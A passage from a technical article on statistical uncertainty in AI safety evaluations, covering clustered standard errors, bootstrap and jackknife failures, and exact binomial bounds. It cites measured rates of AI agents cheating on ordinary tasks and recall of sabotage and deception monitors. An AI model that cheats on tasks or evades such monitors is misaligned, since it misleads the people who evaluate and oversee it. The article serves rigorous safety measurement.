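The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a score for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In results from November 2026, it was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

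Suppose, for simplicity, that each scenario has one variant, so that a model completes 125 runs. (The real number must be higher, since the 1.1% reported for GPT-6.2 Sol is not a multiple of 1/125.) A rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats at random in 8% of runs regardless of the scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The average is the same, but ρ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The next table gives the standard error of an 8% rate in percentage points for several designs.

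| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Unless ρ is close to zero, running the same 25 scenarios ten times as often reduces uncertainty very little. At ρ = 0.5, doubling the number of scenarios reduces it more, with a fifth as many total runs. Cheating seems likely to have a substantial ρ, because an agent can only exploit a loophole that the scenario contains. New scenarios take more work than extra runs, but a developer who wants to know how an agent will behave in unfamiliar tasks has no easier substitute.

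Even 25 may overstate the number of independent scenarios, because they share 11 environments. If each environment holds two or three scenarios and the two in which the model always cheats are in the same environment, clustering by environment raises the standard error from 5.4 to 7.7 points. If those two are in different environments, the standard error stays at about 5.3 points. With only 11 environments, the evaluator would also use a t multiplier of 1.81 for a one-sided bound, so the upper bound on this model's cheating rate would be about 22% in the first case and 18% in the second.

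## Which metrics break the linear approximation?

Summing influence values within clusters accounts for dependence between items, but it doesn't correct influence values that are wrong. For some metrics, the influence values are zero or infinite even though the metric varies a lot from one evaluation to the next. Examples are the median, recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, the failure rate of the worst category and a pass/fail verdict. The bootstrap works for only some of these metrics.

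### What smoothness requires

Let F be a distribution of items and T(F) the metric calculated from it. Suppose F changes by a small amount t in a direction h, for instance towards more failures on fraud prompts. T is Hadamard differentiable at F if

[T(F + t h_t) − T(F)] / t → T′(h)

whenever t shrinks to zero and the directions h_t approach h, and if T′ is continuous and linear. Linearity means that the effects of two small changes add up and that reversing a change reverses its effect. The infinitesimal jackknife relies on this when it combines the effects of separate items.

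The linear approximation fails for the absolute value of an average when the true average is zero, because a small step in either direction raises the absolute value. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, study functions like this one, which have a slope in every direction, but whose slope isn't a linear function of the direction. They show that when the underlying estimates, such as the average, are approximately normal in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap gives the right large-sample distribution if and only if the function is fully differentiable. A metric whose own large-sample distribution isn't normal is therefore a warning that the bootstrap fails.

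The theorem concerns the derivative at the population, but the infinitesimal jackknife takes the derivative at the sample. A metric can change smoothly with the population but in jumps in a sample of 100 items, in which case the infinitesimal jackknife fails and the bootstrap can work. If the metric has a kink at the population, both fail. AUROC causes neither problem, and *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) derives AUROC's variance from a linear approximation.

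### The median and other quantiles

Suppose a red team breaks a safeguard in each of 100 sessions, and the evaluator reports the median time this took. The 40th shortest session took 36 minutes, the 50th 41.9, the 51st 42.1 and the 61st 49, so the median is 42 minutes.

With an odd number of sessions, a tiny shift in weight would not change the median, so every influence value and the standard error would be zero. With 100 sessions, even the tiniest shift makes the weighted median jump from 42 to 41.9 or 42.1, so the derivative is infinite.

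The leave-one-out jackknife gives a finite answer, but a poor one. Removing any of the 50 shorter sessions makes the median 42.1, and removing any of the 50 longer ones makes it 41.9. With X_(k) for the k-th smallest value, the jackknife formula becomes

Var = ((n − 1)/4) (X_(51) − X_(50))²

The standard error is 1.0 minute here, but it would have been 9.9 minutes if the two middle sessions had been two minutes apart. The size of that gap is mostly chance, however many sessions there are. *Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median* shows that in large samples the jackknife variance estimate equals the true variance multiplied by W², where W is an exponential random variable with mean 1, so the estimate is too low in 63% of samples. In a simulation with 10,000 samples of 50 values, the 95% interval covered the true median 70% of the time. Reaching 95% coverage would require multiplying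 the standard error by 15.3 instead of 1.96.

The correct large-sample variance of the p-th quantile is

Var = p(1 − p) / (n f²)

where f is the population's density at that quantile, meaning how closely the values are packed there. The analyst has to estimate f, and one way is to average over many gaps instead of one. The 21 gaps between the 40th and 61st sessions add up to 13 minutes, which gives a standard error of √100 × 13 / (2 × 21) = 3.1 minutes. Using more gaps reduces the noise, but it also brings in values far from the median, where the density may differ.

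The bootstrap does this averaging automatically. The number of draws from the shorter half of the sessions has a standard deviation of 5, so the median of a bootstrap round typically lies several places from the middle and crosses several gaps. By contrast, *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) describes the leave-one-out changes as too local. Bickel and Freedman proved in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (1981) that the bootstrap is valid for quantiles in large samples. The bootstrap's variance estimate also needs a mild condition on extreme values, according to Ghosh, Parr and colleagues. Any score with fixed limits meets this condition.

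The bootstrap doesn't need random draws for the median. Efron and, independently, Maritz and Jarrett derived the median's bootstrap variance directly. With an odd number n of items, the median of a bootstrap round exceeds X_(k) when at most (n − 1)/2 of the draws are X_(k) or smaller. The binomial distribution gives that probability for every k, which determines the median's whole bootstrap distribution.

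A jackknife that deletes groups of items can work too. *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* shows that for quantiles the number of deleted items has to grow with the sample size.

An even simpler method needs neither a density nor a standard error. The number of sessions shorter than the true median has a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability ½, so it lies between 40 and 60 with probability 96.5%. The interval from the 40th to the 61st shortest session, 36 to 49 minutes, therefore contains the true median with 96.5% confidence. This order-statistic interval works for any quantile of a continuous measurement if the items are independent, but extreme quantiles require many items. For example, the highest value in a sample is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 99th percentile only if the sample has at least 299 items.

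### Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate

Safety monitors often have to keep false positives rare, so evaluators compare them at a fixed false-positive rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, tests probes for sabotage and deception at a 1% rate. The evaluator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless cases' scores and reports recall, the share of harmful cases that score above it. The threshold is an estimated quantile, and error in that estimate causes error in recall.

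Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, give a variance formula based on an idea of Linnet's. With R for recall, α for the false-alarm rate, and n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless cases, it is

Var = R(1 − R)/n₁ + r² α(1 − α)/n₀

The first term is the ordinary variance of a proportion. The second comes from the threshold. The ratio r is the density of harmful scores at the threshold divided by the density of harmless ones. It is also the slope there of the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate. If r is 12, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless cases that actually flags 1.1% raises recall by about 1.2 percentage points.

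For instance, if harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and harmful scores with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, then recall is 75% and r is 11.9 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Harmful cases | Harmless cases | SE if the threshold were known (points) | SE with an estimated threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

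In the first row, an interval that ignores the threshold's error would cover the true recall only about 78% of the time. Collecting more harmless cases, which are usually cheap, helps more here than collecting more harmful ones.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to estimate r, but only ten of the 1,000 harmless cases lie above the threshold. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, derive the same kind of linear expansion for randomised experiments. They warn that the usual slope estimates become unreliable in the extreme tail, and propose a special estimator for that region.

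The bootstrap avoids estimating the density. In each round, the evaluator redraws the harmful and harmless cases separately, sets the threshold again and recalculates recall. The *ci.se* function in the R package pROC does this. Another R package, *SenSpe*, calculates the bootstrap variance exactly, using a method by Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023). In its example, which has 100 cases in each group, the estimated specificity at 95% sensitivity is 30%, with a variance of 0.0060. The formula for a simple proportion, which ignores uncertainty in the threshold, would give only 0.0021, so that uncertainty accounts for about two thirds of the variance.

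A bootstrap interval can still be poor in small samples. Zhou and Qin simulated 20 cases per group with a true sensitivity of 93% at 80% specificity. A bias-corrected bootstrap interval, the best method until then, covered the true value 71% of the time. Zhou and Qin raised coverage to 93% by adding about two artificial successes and two artificial failures, then building the interval from the mean and standard error of 500 bootstrap estimates. They also used real data from 21 melanoma patients and 51 people with benign lesions. The estimate there was 71%, but the older interval ran from 100% to 100%, while theirs ran from 29% to 93%.

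The evaluator can often avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on separate data and then freezing it. Recall and the false-alarm rate on fresh cases are then plain proportions, so the formula for a failure rate works for both. With 1,000 fresh harmless cases, a measured false-alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 points. *pROC* stresses that intervals at a fixed threshold and at a fixed specificity are not interchangeable. A deployed monitor has one threshold, so results at a frozen threshold seem better suited to a decision about deployment. Recall at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% is more useful for comparing monitors.

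### The highest score in a sample

Suppose an evaluator rates the severity of 500 responses from 0 to 10 and the highest rating is 7.2. Small changes to the responses' weights don't change this maximum, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives a standard error of zero.

The bootstrap does little better for the maximum. The chance that a bootstrap round includes the top response is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^500, or 63%. In those rounds the maximum is 7.2 again, and in the others it is lower. The upper end of a percentile interval is therefore 7.2, although the population almost certainly contains worse responses. More data doesn't fix this, because the 63% barely changes with the sample size. *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* gives a proof for a uniform distribution. Bickel and Freedman included counter-examples in their 1981 paper. Loh (1984) replied in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling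 Methods* that resampling can still produce valid intervals for an endpoint in some situations.

A claim about a high quantile is easier to defend. If the 500 responses are independent, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at least 99.4% of the population scores 7.2 or lower.

To go beyond the highest observed score, the evaluator needs a model of the tail. Extreme-value theory provides one. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cutoff u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If k of n scores exceed u, the estimated chance of a score above some higher value x is

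P(score > x) = (k/n) (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. A negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit, and a positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very high scores are less rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes (k/n) e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose a classifier gives each response an unbounded harm score, with 50 of 2,000 scores above 3 and σ = 0.8. The evaluator wants to know how often scores will exceed 10, a level no test response reached.

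| Shape ξ | Estimated responses above 10, per million |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 159 |

With 50 scores above the cutoff, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish these three shapes. A higher cutoff improves the Pareto approximation but leaves fewer scores to fit.

The method also assumes that responses are independent and that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the data. A new attack that works by a different mechanism would break the second assumption. The score must also be numeric, because yes-or-no outcomes have no tail to extrapolate, and it must keep tracking real harm at levels nobody has observed. Extreme-value estimates are probably more useful for judging how bad rare cases could plausibly be than as the sole basis for a safety bound.

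### The worst of ten categories

Developers may also report the failure rate in the worst harm category or for the strongest attack. This metric is smooth if one category is clearly the worst, because it still equals that category's rate after small changes. When two categories tie for worst, a small increase in either rate raises the metric, but a small decrease in only one doesn't lower it.

If all ten categories have a true failure rate of 5% and the evaluator tests 100 items in each, the worst observed rate averages 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. It averages more than the true worst rate of 5% because the evaluator picks whichever category happened to fail most often.

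A typical result would be 9, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 failures in the ten categories. The infinitesimal jackknife treats the category with nine failures as if the evaluator had chosen it in advance. The bootstrap redraws the items within each category and takes the new maximum each time.

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 2.9 | 3.4% to 14.6% |
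| Bootstrap, percentile interval | 2.2 | 7% to 15% |
| Bootstrap, pivot interval | 2.2 | 3% to 11% |

The percentile interval doesn't contain the true rate of 5%. The bootstrap maximum averages 10.3%, further from the true rate than the observed 9%, because each resample again takes the highest rate among the categories. The pivot interval contains 5% here, but the bootstrap estimates the upward bias at 1.3 points when the true bias is 3.6, because it treats chance gaps between the categories as real differences.

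The infinitesimal jackknife interval contains 5% in about 96% of such evaluations, because it is too wide and the extra width offsets the bias. With 100 tied categories, coverage would fall to about 65%.

All of those misses are too high, so they would not make a system look safer than it is. To get an upper bound on the worst category, the evaluator can calculate an ordinary 95% upper bound for each category and report the highest, which is 13.7% here. The evaluator doesn't have to correct for testing ten categories, because the truly worst category's own bound is valid 95% of the time and the highest bound can't be below it.

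Reporting only the best of several results can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten system prompts, each on its own 100 items, and reports the one with the fewest failures. If all ten have a true failure rate of 5%, the best observed rate averages 2.0%. The usual upper bound calculated from that prompt's results falls below 5% in 72% of cases, compared with 12% for a prompt chosen in advance. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies this selection bias in randomised experiments and finds that the standard bootstrap needs adjusting when the options are tied.

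### Remedies for ties

The evaluator can split the sample, as with optimised attacks, using half of the items to pick a category or prompt and the other half to estimate its failure rate. If this leaves 50 of the chosen category's 100 items for the estimate, the standard error at a failure rate of 5% rises from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The method suits a winning prompt, because the evaluator wants the failure rate of the prompt that was picked. It is less suitable for the worst category, because the first half may pick the wrong one, and a bound on that category's failure rate may not hold for the worst category.

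Simultaneous intervals use all the data. The lower limit on the worst rate must allow for an unlucky result in any of the ten categories, so the evaluator divides the 2.5% error allowance by ten. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and lowers the limit from 3.4% to 1.0%. The upper limit stays at 14.6%. The interval is valid in large samples whether or not categories are tied, but it is wide.

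Another remedy is to draw only m of the n items in each bootstrap round and multiply the deviations from the observed result by √(m/n). With small m, each round is so noisy that the chance gaps between the categories matter less. *Resampling Fewer than n Observations* (Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, 1997) reports that this has worked in all known realistic cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails. Where the ordinary bootstrap works, this method is less precise. The next table shows the method applied to the ten categories.

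| Items drawn per category | Estimated bias (points) | Corrected worst rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (ordinary bootstrap) | 1.3 | 7.7% |
| 25 | 2.3 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.2% |

The true bias is 3.6 points, so smaller draws give a better estimate here, but the estimate depends on m. *Adaptive Bag of Little Bootstraps for Nonsmooth Robust Inference* (2026) identifies this strong dependence as the method's drawback. If m is too small, each round contains too few failures for the large-sample theory to apply.

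Subsampling draws the m items without replacement, which also helps with metrics that are sensitive to duplicates, such as the similarity of the two most similar attacks in a set. An ordinary bootstrap round nearly always contains exact copies, which would make that similarity perfect. *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020) describes an estimator for which repeated values are the main reason the bootstrap fails.

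Fang and Santos keep the full-size bootstrap but combine it with an estimate of the directional derivative. To apply this to the worst category, the evaluator decides which categories are close enough to count as tied, then takes the largest bootstrap deviation among them. If the evaluator counts all ten as tied with a common rate of 5%, the estimated bias is about 3.4 points, close to the true 3.6. The result depends on the cutoff for a tie. If one category is worse than the rest but falls within the cutoff, the correction is too large and the corrected worst rate is too low. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound should therefore leave the estimate uncorrected.

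Smoothing replaces the maximum with a metric that has a derivative everywhere, for example

M = (1/t) log( (1/K) Σ e^(t s̄_k) )

where s̄_k is the failure rate in category k and K the number of categories. A larger t brings M closer to the maximum. With t = 50, M is 6.1% for the ten categories. The infinitesimal jackknife gives it a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of 3.4% to 8.7%. But M is no longer the worst rate. If one category had a true rate of 15% and the other nine 5%, M would be 10.5%, which could hide a serious problem.

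### Calibration error

A monitor that outputs probabilities is well calibrated if about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% are really harmful. Evaluators commonly sort cases into bins by predicted probability and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) |y̅_b − p̅_b|

where y̅_b is the share of harmful cases in bin b, p̅_b the average prediction and n_b the number of cases. Each absolute value has a kink at zero, which is exactly where a well-calibrated monitor lies.

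Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor is tested on 1,000 cases spread evenly over ten bins. Its true calibration error is zero, but the observed value averages about 3.2%, because chance gaps in either direction count as errors. For a typical result, the infinitesimal jackknife gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of 0.6% to 5.7%, which wrongly rules out perfect calibration. The bootstrap adds further chance gaps when it resamples the cases, so the calibration error averages about 4.5% across resamples. Bickel and colleagues analyse the same failure for the absolute value of an average.

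The differences y̅_b − p̅_b are smooth as long as their signs don't change. The evaluator can report an interval for each bin, using a multiplier of 2.81 standard errors so that the intervals cover all ten differences at once. For a bin with 100 cases and predictions near 25%, the interval extends 12 percentage points on each side. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so its standard error is simple to compute. However, it combines calibration with the monitor's ability to separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

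Bin edges are another source of jumps. Some evaluators choose edges that put the same number of cases in each bin, which makes the edges estimated quantiles. Choosing fixed edges before looking at the data removes the problem without any drawback.

### Votes, ranks and verdicts

A majority vote within each item doesn't break the linear approximation. When three judges vote on every response, the evaluator can store the majority's verdict as the item's score. The failure rate is then an average of stored scores, and reweighting items never changes a verdict. The approximation breaks when the metric depends on a majority across items, for example if a developer calls a model unsafe in a category when it fails more than half of the prompts. That result jumps at 50%, so the evaluator should put the interval on the share of failed prompts.

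A pass/fail verdict jumps in the same way. The example classifier's failure rate of 16% passes a limit of 20%, and tiny changes in weight don't change that, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives the verdict a standard error of zero. About 92% of bootstrap rounds would pass, but that doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the true rate is below the limit. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the share of passing rounds would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, however many items the evaluator tested. Reporting the upper bound on the failure rate, 20.3% in this example, avoids this problem.

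Ranks depend on the scores, which are smooth. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank as 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its lower end. This method is simple but conservative. For two independent scores with the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 3.9 standard errors, while a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they differ by about 2.8. An evaluator with the influence values can use intervals for the differences instead, but this requires one comparison for every pair of models.

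If the scores' intervals leave out a source of variation, neither approach accounts for it. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A ranking meant to hold for new subjects needs intervals clustered by subject.

| Metric | Infinitesimal jackknife | Bootstrap | Remedy |
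|---|---|---|---|
| Median or other quantile | Zero or infinite unless the analyst estimates a density | Works, except at extreme quantiles | Order-statistic interval |
| Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Needs the slope of the ROC curve | Works with enough harmless cases near the threshold | Reset the threshold in each round, or freeze it using separate data |
| Highest score | Standard error of zero | Never exceeds the observed maximum | Bound a high quantile, or fit an extreme-value model |
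| Worst category or strongest attack | Ignores the selection; fails at ties | Fails at ties | Highest of the separate upper bounds |
| Best of several prompts | Upper bound too low | Fails at ties | Test the winner on fresh items |
| Binned calibration error | Fails near perfect calibration | Fails near perfect calibration | Intervals for signed gaps with fixed bin edges, or the Brier score |
| Majority vote within each item | Works | Works | None needed |
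| Rank | Zero unless scores tie | Fails at ties | Intervals for scores or their differences |
| Pass/fail verdict | Zero away from the limit | Fails at the limit | Bound on the underlying rate |

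## How accurate are the intervals with few items or rare failures?

Even when the metric is smooth and the items are independent, the interval T ± 1.96 SE relies on a normal approximation that needs enough items and enough failures. Costly evaluations often have few items, and a system nearly ready for deployment rarely fails. In both cases the interval's upper bound on the failure rate tends to be too low, and the ordinary bootstrap does little better.

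### No failures in 300 items

Suppose a system handles all 300 items in an evaluation correctly. Every score equals the average, so every influence value is zero, and so is the infinitesimal jackknife standard error. The bootstrap standard error is also zero, because every round draws 300 successes. Both methods put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0%.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent items is (1 − p)^300. That is 22% for a true rate of 0.5% and 4.9% for a true rate of 1%. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

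upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bound. To get the bound below 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995 items without a failure. Reaching that bound with fewer items requires an extra assumption, such as an extreme-value model for numeric scores.

The same reasoning works for an average over harm categories, but the bound depends on the weights. In the earlier example, 600 prompts are split among four equally weighted categories, one of which has only 20 prompts. If the system never fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is highest in the small category, at 13.9%. Since that category has a weight of one quarter, the bound on the average is 3.5%. Pooling all 600 prompts would give a bound of 0.5%.

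### One or two failures

With two failures in 300 items, the normal interval runs from −0.3% to 1.6%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low because the formula uses a standard error of 0.47 percentage points, calculated from the observed rate of 0.67%. If the true rate were 2%, the standard error would be 0.81 points.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses a different standard error for each candidate rate. It contains every rate θ that satisfies

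|p − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

where p is now the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for θ gives

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For two failures in 300, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 2.4%.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer has a 5% probability. The table compares one-sided 95% upper bounds for 300 items.

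| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.88% | 1.48% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 1.44% | 1.99% | 2.08% |
| 10 | 5.04% | 5.50% | 5.59% |

If the true rate is 1%, the normal bound is too low whenever the system fails at most once, which happens in 20% of evaluations. The exact bound is too low only when there are no failures, which happens in 4.9% of evaluations. Wilson's bound comes close to 95% coverage, but at a true rate of 0.9% it is too low in 6.6% of evaluations. The exact bound seems the better choice for a safety claim, since it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate and is only about 0.1 percentage points higher than Wilson's here.

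### Coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal interval.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets of each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Both the normal interval and a percentile bootstrap with 10,000 rounds contained the true accuracy less often than intended. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval came close to the intended coverage at all four sizes.

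The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true accuracies, and coverage is much lower at the extremes. With 100 items and a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of evaluations have no failures and get an interval of zero width, so the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

In a second design, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions into 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five and gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters achieved the intended coverage at every sample size, while clustered standard errors and a cluster bootstrap both missed it in small samples. The test was demanding because the correlation between two questions in a cluster averaged about 0.6, higher than in the three public benchmarks that Miller measured.

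Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied the high recall and precision that good text classifiers achieve. With a true recall of 95% and 20 positive cases, both the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap covered the true value about 66% of the time. With 10 positive cases, coverage fell to 40% for the normal interval and 38% for the bootstrap. Perfect scores are again the cause. A classifier with 95% recall gets a perfect score on 10 cases 60% of the time.

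Anglin found that the alternatives did much better:

- Wilson's coverage fell no lower than 89%, with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%.
- The Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then uses the normal formula, never fell below 92.5%.
- The exact interval had at least 95% coverage throughout, apart from simulation error, and was slightly wider.

For metrics that aren't proportions, Anglin proposes a bootstrap with pseudo-counts, which adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. For F1, it adds one item to each of the four cells of the outcome table. In simulations where 10% of texts were positive, this kept coverage for F1 close to 95% in almost all settings. The plain percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, and often stayed below 95% with 100 to 300.

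Coverage depends on how many artificial items are added. For proportions, adding two of each outcome sometimes cut coverage to 25% in samples below 50, because the interval then lay entirely below a high true value. This error understates a classifier's performance, so it is less dangerous than the plain bootstrap's usual error of setting the lower bound too high.

Anglin calculates that an evaluator needs about 145 positive cases to estimate a recall of 90% to within five points on each side with an Agresti–Coull interval. If only 1% of randomly chosen conversations contain a harmful request, the evaluator would have to label about 14,500 conversations to find that many.

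### An exact interval for F1

Anglin treats F1 as a metric without a binomial formula, but F1 is a function of a single proportion. Let q be the number of true positives divided by the number of true positives and errors together. Then

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

In the example of 200 conversations, q is 40/72. If the conversations are independent, then given that 72 of them fall into these outcomes, the number of true positives among the 72 follows a binomial distribution. The evaluator can therefore calculate a Wilson or exact interval for q and convert its endpoints to F1 values. The Wilson interval for q runs from 0.441 to 0.665, which gives 0.612 to 0.799 for F1.

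An exact bound also works for a perfect score. With 20 true positives and no errors, F1 is 1 and its closed-form standard error is zero, but the exact one-sided lower bound is 0.925.

### Skewness and one-sided bounds

When failures are rare, the distribution of the observed failure rate has a long tail to the right. The estimated standard error also tends to be small when the observed rate is low. As a result, the normal upper bound is too low most often in the evaluations that happened to produce few failures. For an average, the coverage of the one-sided 95% upper bound is approximately

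0.95 − 0.11 κ / √n

where κ is the skewness of the item scores. For x failures among many items, κ/√n is about 1/√x, so the loss depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of items. Ten failures cost about 3.5 points of coverage and a hundred cost about one. The formula leaves out the jumps in coverage that occur because failures are whole numbers, which make matters worse for very small counts.

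The normal lower bound is also too low, so it covers too often, by nearly as much as the upper bound covers too rarely. These errors largely cancel in a two-sided interval. A method can therefore have good two-sided coverage in a simulation and still give upper bounds that are too low, so evaluators who need an upper bound should check its coverage separately.

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) describes methods that correct for skewness. The one-sided coverage error of these methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the normal interval.

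DiCiccio and Efron's main example is the correlation between two blood counts in 20 patients, which was 0.72. If the counts are normally distributed, the exact 90% interval is 0.47 to 0.86, but the usual normal interval is 0.55 to 0.90. Two of the corrected methods, the BCa and ABC intervals explained below, matched the exact interval to two decimal places, and a third gave 0.45 to 0.87. They add that the small-sample gains have been less striking in some problems where the analyst assumes no particular distribution, as is usual in AI evaluations.

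### The BCa bootstrap

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1987, resamples as usual but reads the bounds from different percentiles. For a one-sided upper bound with z = 1.645, it replaces the 95th percentile with the percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of bootstrap results below the original estimate, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. It comes from the influence values:

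a = Σ U_i³ / ( 6 (Σ U_i²)^1.5 )

*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) repeats a remark by DiCiccio and Efron that BCa strikes some people as "unbootstraplike", because the acceleration constant *a* doesn't come from the bootstrap draws. An evaluator who has run the infinitesimal jackknife already has everything needed to calculate *a*.

With counts, many bootstrap results equal the original estimate exactly, and two correct implementations of published BCa formulas can give bounds that differ by a factor of two because they treat these ties differently. For two failures in 300, a is 0.117. DiCiccio and Efron calculate z₀ from the share of results strictly below the estimate, which gives an upper bound of 1.3%. *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap* also counts the ties, which gives 2.7%. Counting half of the ties gives 2.0%, close to the exact bound of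 2.1%.

BCa also doesn't help when a sample has no failures, because every bootstrap result is then identical. In Anglin's simulations, its coverage was still too low with fewer than 50 cases at a true rate of 90%, and with fewer than 75 at 95%. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) objects more generally that the faster convergence is only of theoretical interest, because all the intervals are similar when n is large, and that bootstrap intervals do worse than classical ones when n is small. That is a good argument for using a binomial interval when one exists, but the argument is weaker for complicated metrics, where the alternative is usually the plain normal interval.

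### ABC intervals

DiCiccio and Efron also developed approximate bootstrap confidence (ABC) intervals, which replace the BCa bootstrap draws with derivatives. For stored item records, the method needs five quantities:

- the metric T at equal weights
- the standard error σ = √(Σ U_i²) / n
- the acceleration a
- the bias estimate b from Jaeckel's memo
- a curvature c, which measures how strongly the metric bends in the direction that matters most

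To find c, the analyst moves all the weights together along the path

w_i(λ) = 1/n + λ U_i / (n² σ)

This gives more weight to items that raise the metric and less to items that lower it. Near λ = 0, the metric rises by σ for each unit of λ. If T″ is its second derivative along the path at λ = 0, then c = T″/(2σ). The remaining steps are

z₀ = a + c − b/σ

k = z₀ + z

λ = k / (1 − a k)²

bound = T(w(λ))

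Here z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% upper bound and −1.645 for a lower bound. The analyst recomputes the metric once at the final weights, so the bound can't be an impossible value as long as those weights stay positive. With numerical derivatives, the calculation takes about two recomputations per item, plus a few more for the path and the bounds.

For F1 in the example, a is −0.004, and b/σ and c are both −0.038, so z₀ is −0.004. The acceleration is tiny, and nearly all of the correction comes from the metric's curvature along the path. The next table compares the results with those of other methods, including the logit interval described earlier for AUROC.

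| Method | 95% interval for F1 | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.619 to 0.809 | 0.635 |
| Logit | 0.611 to 0.799 | 0.629 |
| Wilson interval for q | 0.612 to 0.799 | 0.629 |
| ABC | 0.610 to 0.801 | 0.628 |

The three corrected methods agree closely, and they reproduce the downward shift of the percentile bootstrap without any resampling.

A failure rate is an average, which is linear in the weights, so b and c are zero and only the acceleration matters. The upper bounds for 300 items are as follows.

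| Failures | Logit | ABC | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71% | 1.56% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 2.11% | 1.98% | 2.08% |
| 10 | 5.53% | 5.43% | 5.59% |

ABC is surprisingly accurate even with one failure. With none, the formula for a divides zero by zero.

### When a logit transform is enough

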